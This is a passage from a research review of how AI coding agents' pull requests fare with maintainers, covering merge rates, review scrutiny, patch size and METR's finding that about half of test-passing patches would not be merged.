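Peralta and colleagues excluded pull requests without human comments, but still found clear agent failures in only 35.7% of 353 rejected pull requests. Another 31.2% were rejected for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and the rest had no visible reason.

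A merge is also ambiguous evidence of code quality. In Peralta and colleagues' sample, reviewers had asked for revisions or added their own commits in 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests, but in only 1 of Codex's 167. Codex may have written better code, or its users may have merged it with less scrutiny. Review habits have also changed since AIDev's data ends. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests with no review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the human rate of 14%. Merge rates from 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to what maintainers accept now.

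Unmerged pull requests tend to be slightly larger than merged ones. In a random pair of one merged and one unmerged pull request, the unmerged one would have more changed lines about 58% of the time, ignoring ties. Failed automated checks were more strongly associated with a pull request going unmerged, and each additional failure went with about 15% lower odds of a merge.

Whether agents make larger changes than people depends on the sample. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' pull requests touched fewer files and contained fewer commits than human ones. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) covers 114,134 pull requests in Java projects. It found a median of 93 changed lines of Java with agents and 52 without, although both groups changed a median of three Java files. Those projects were mostly tiny, with a median of three stars, and teams merged the agent-supported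 changes after a median of 0.6 hours and the others after 9.7. In such small teams, the person who launched the agent may often also merge its work.

### Whether maintainers would merge passing patches

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, avoided many of these problems by showing maintainers patches for known tasks without saying who wrote them. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that five models wrote for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. All but 31 had passed the hidden tests.

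The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the developers' original patches, which the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this correction, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower on average with maintainers than on the automated tests. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

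Some rejected patches passed the tests but broke other code or didn't properly fix the issue. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. METR made the review more lenient by removing leftover debugging files and telling maintainers not to require new tests. However, the models couldn't respond to comments, as a human contributor normally would, which made the review harsher. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better.

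All the models' patches came from a single scaffold, in runs published by Epoch AI, so METR's result can't show whether maintainers would prefer a pipeline's shorter patches. Within that scaffold, GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than Anthropic's models. Goel and colleagues likewise found that the amount of unneeded code in a patch depended much more on the model than on the agent that ran it.
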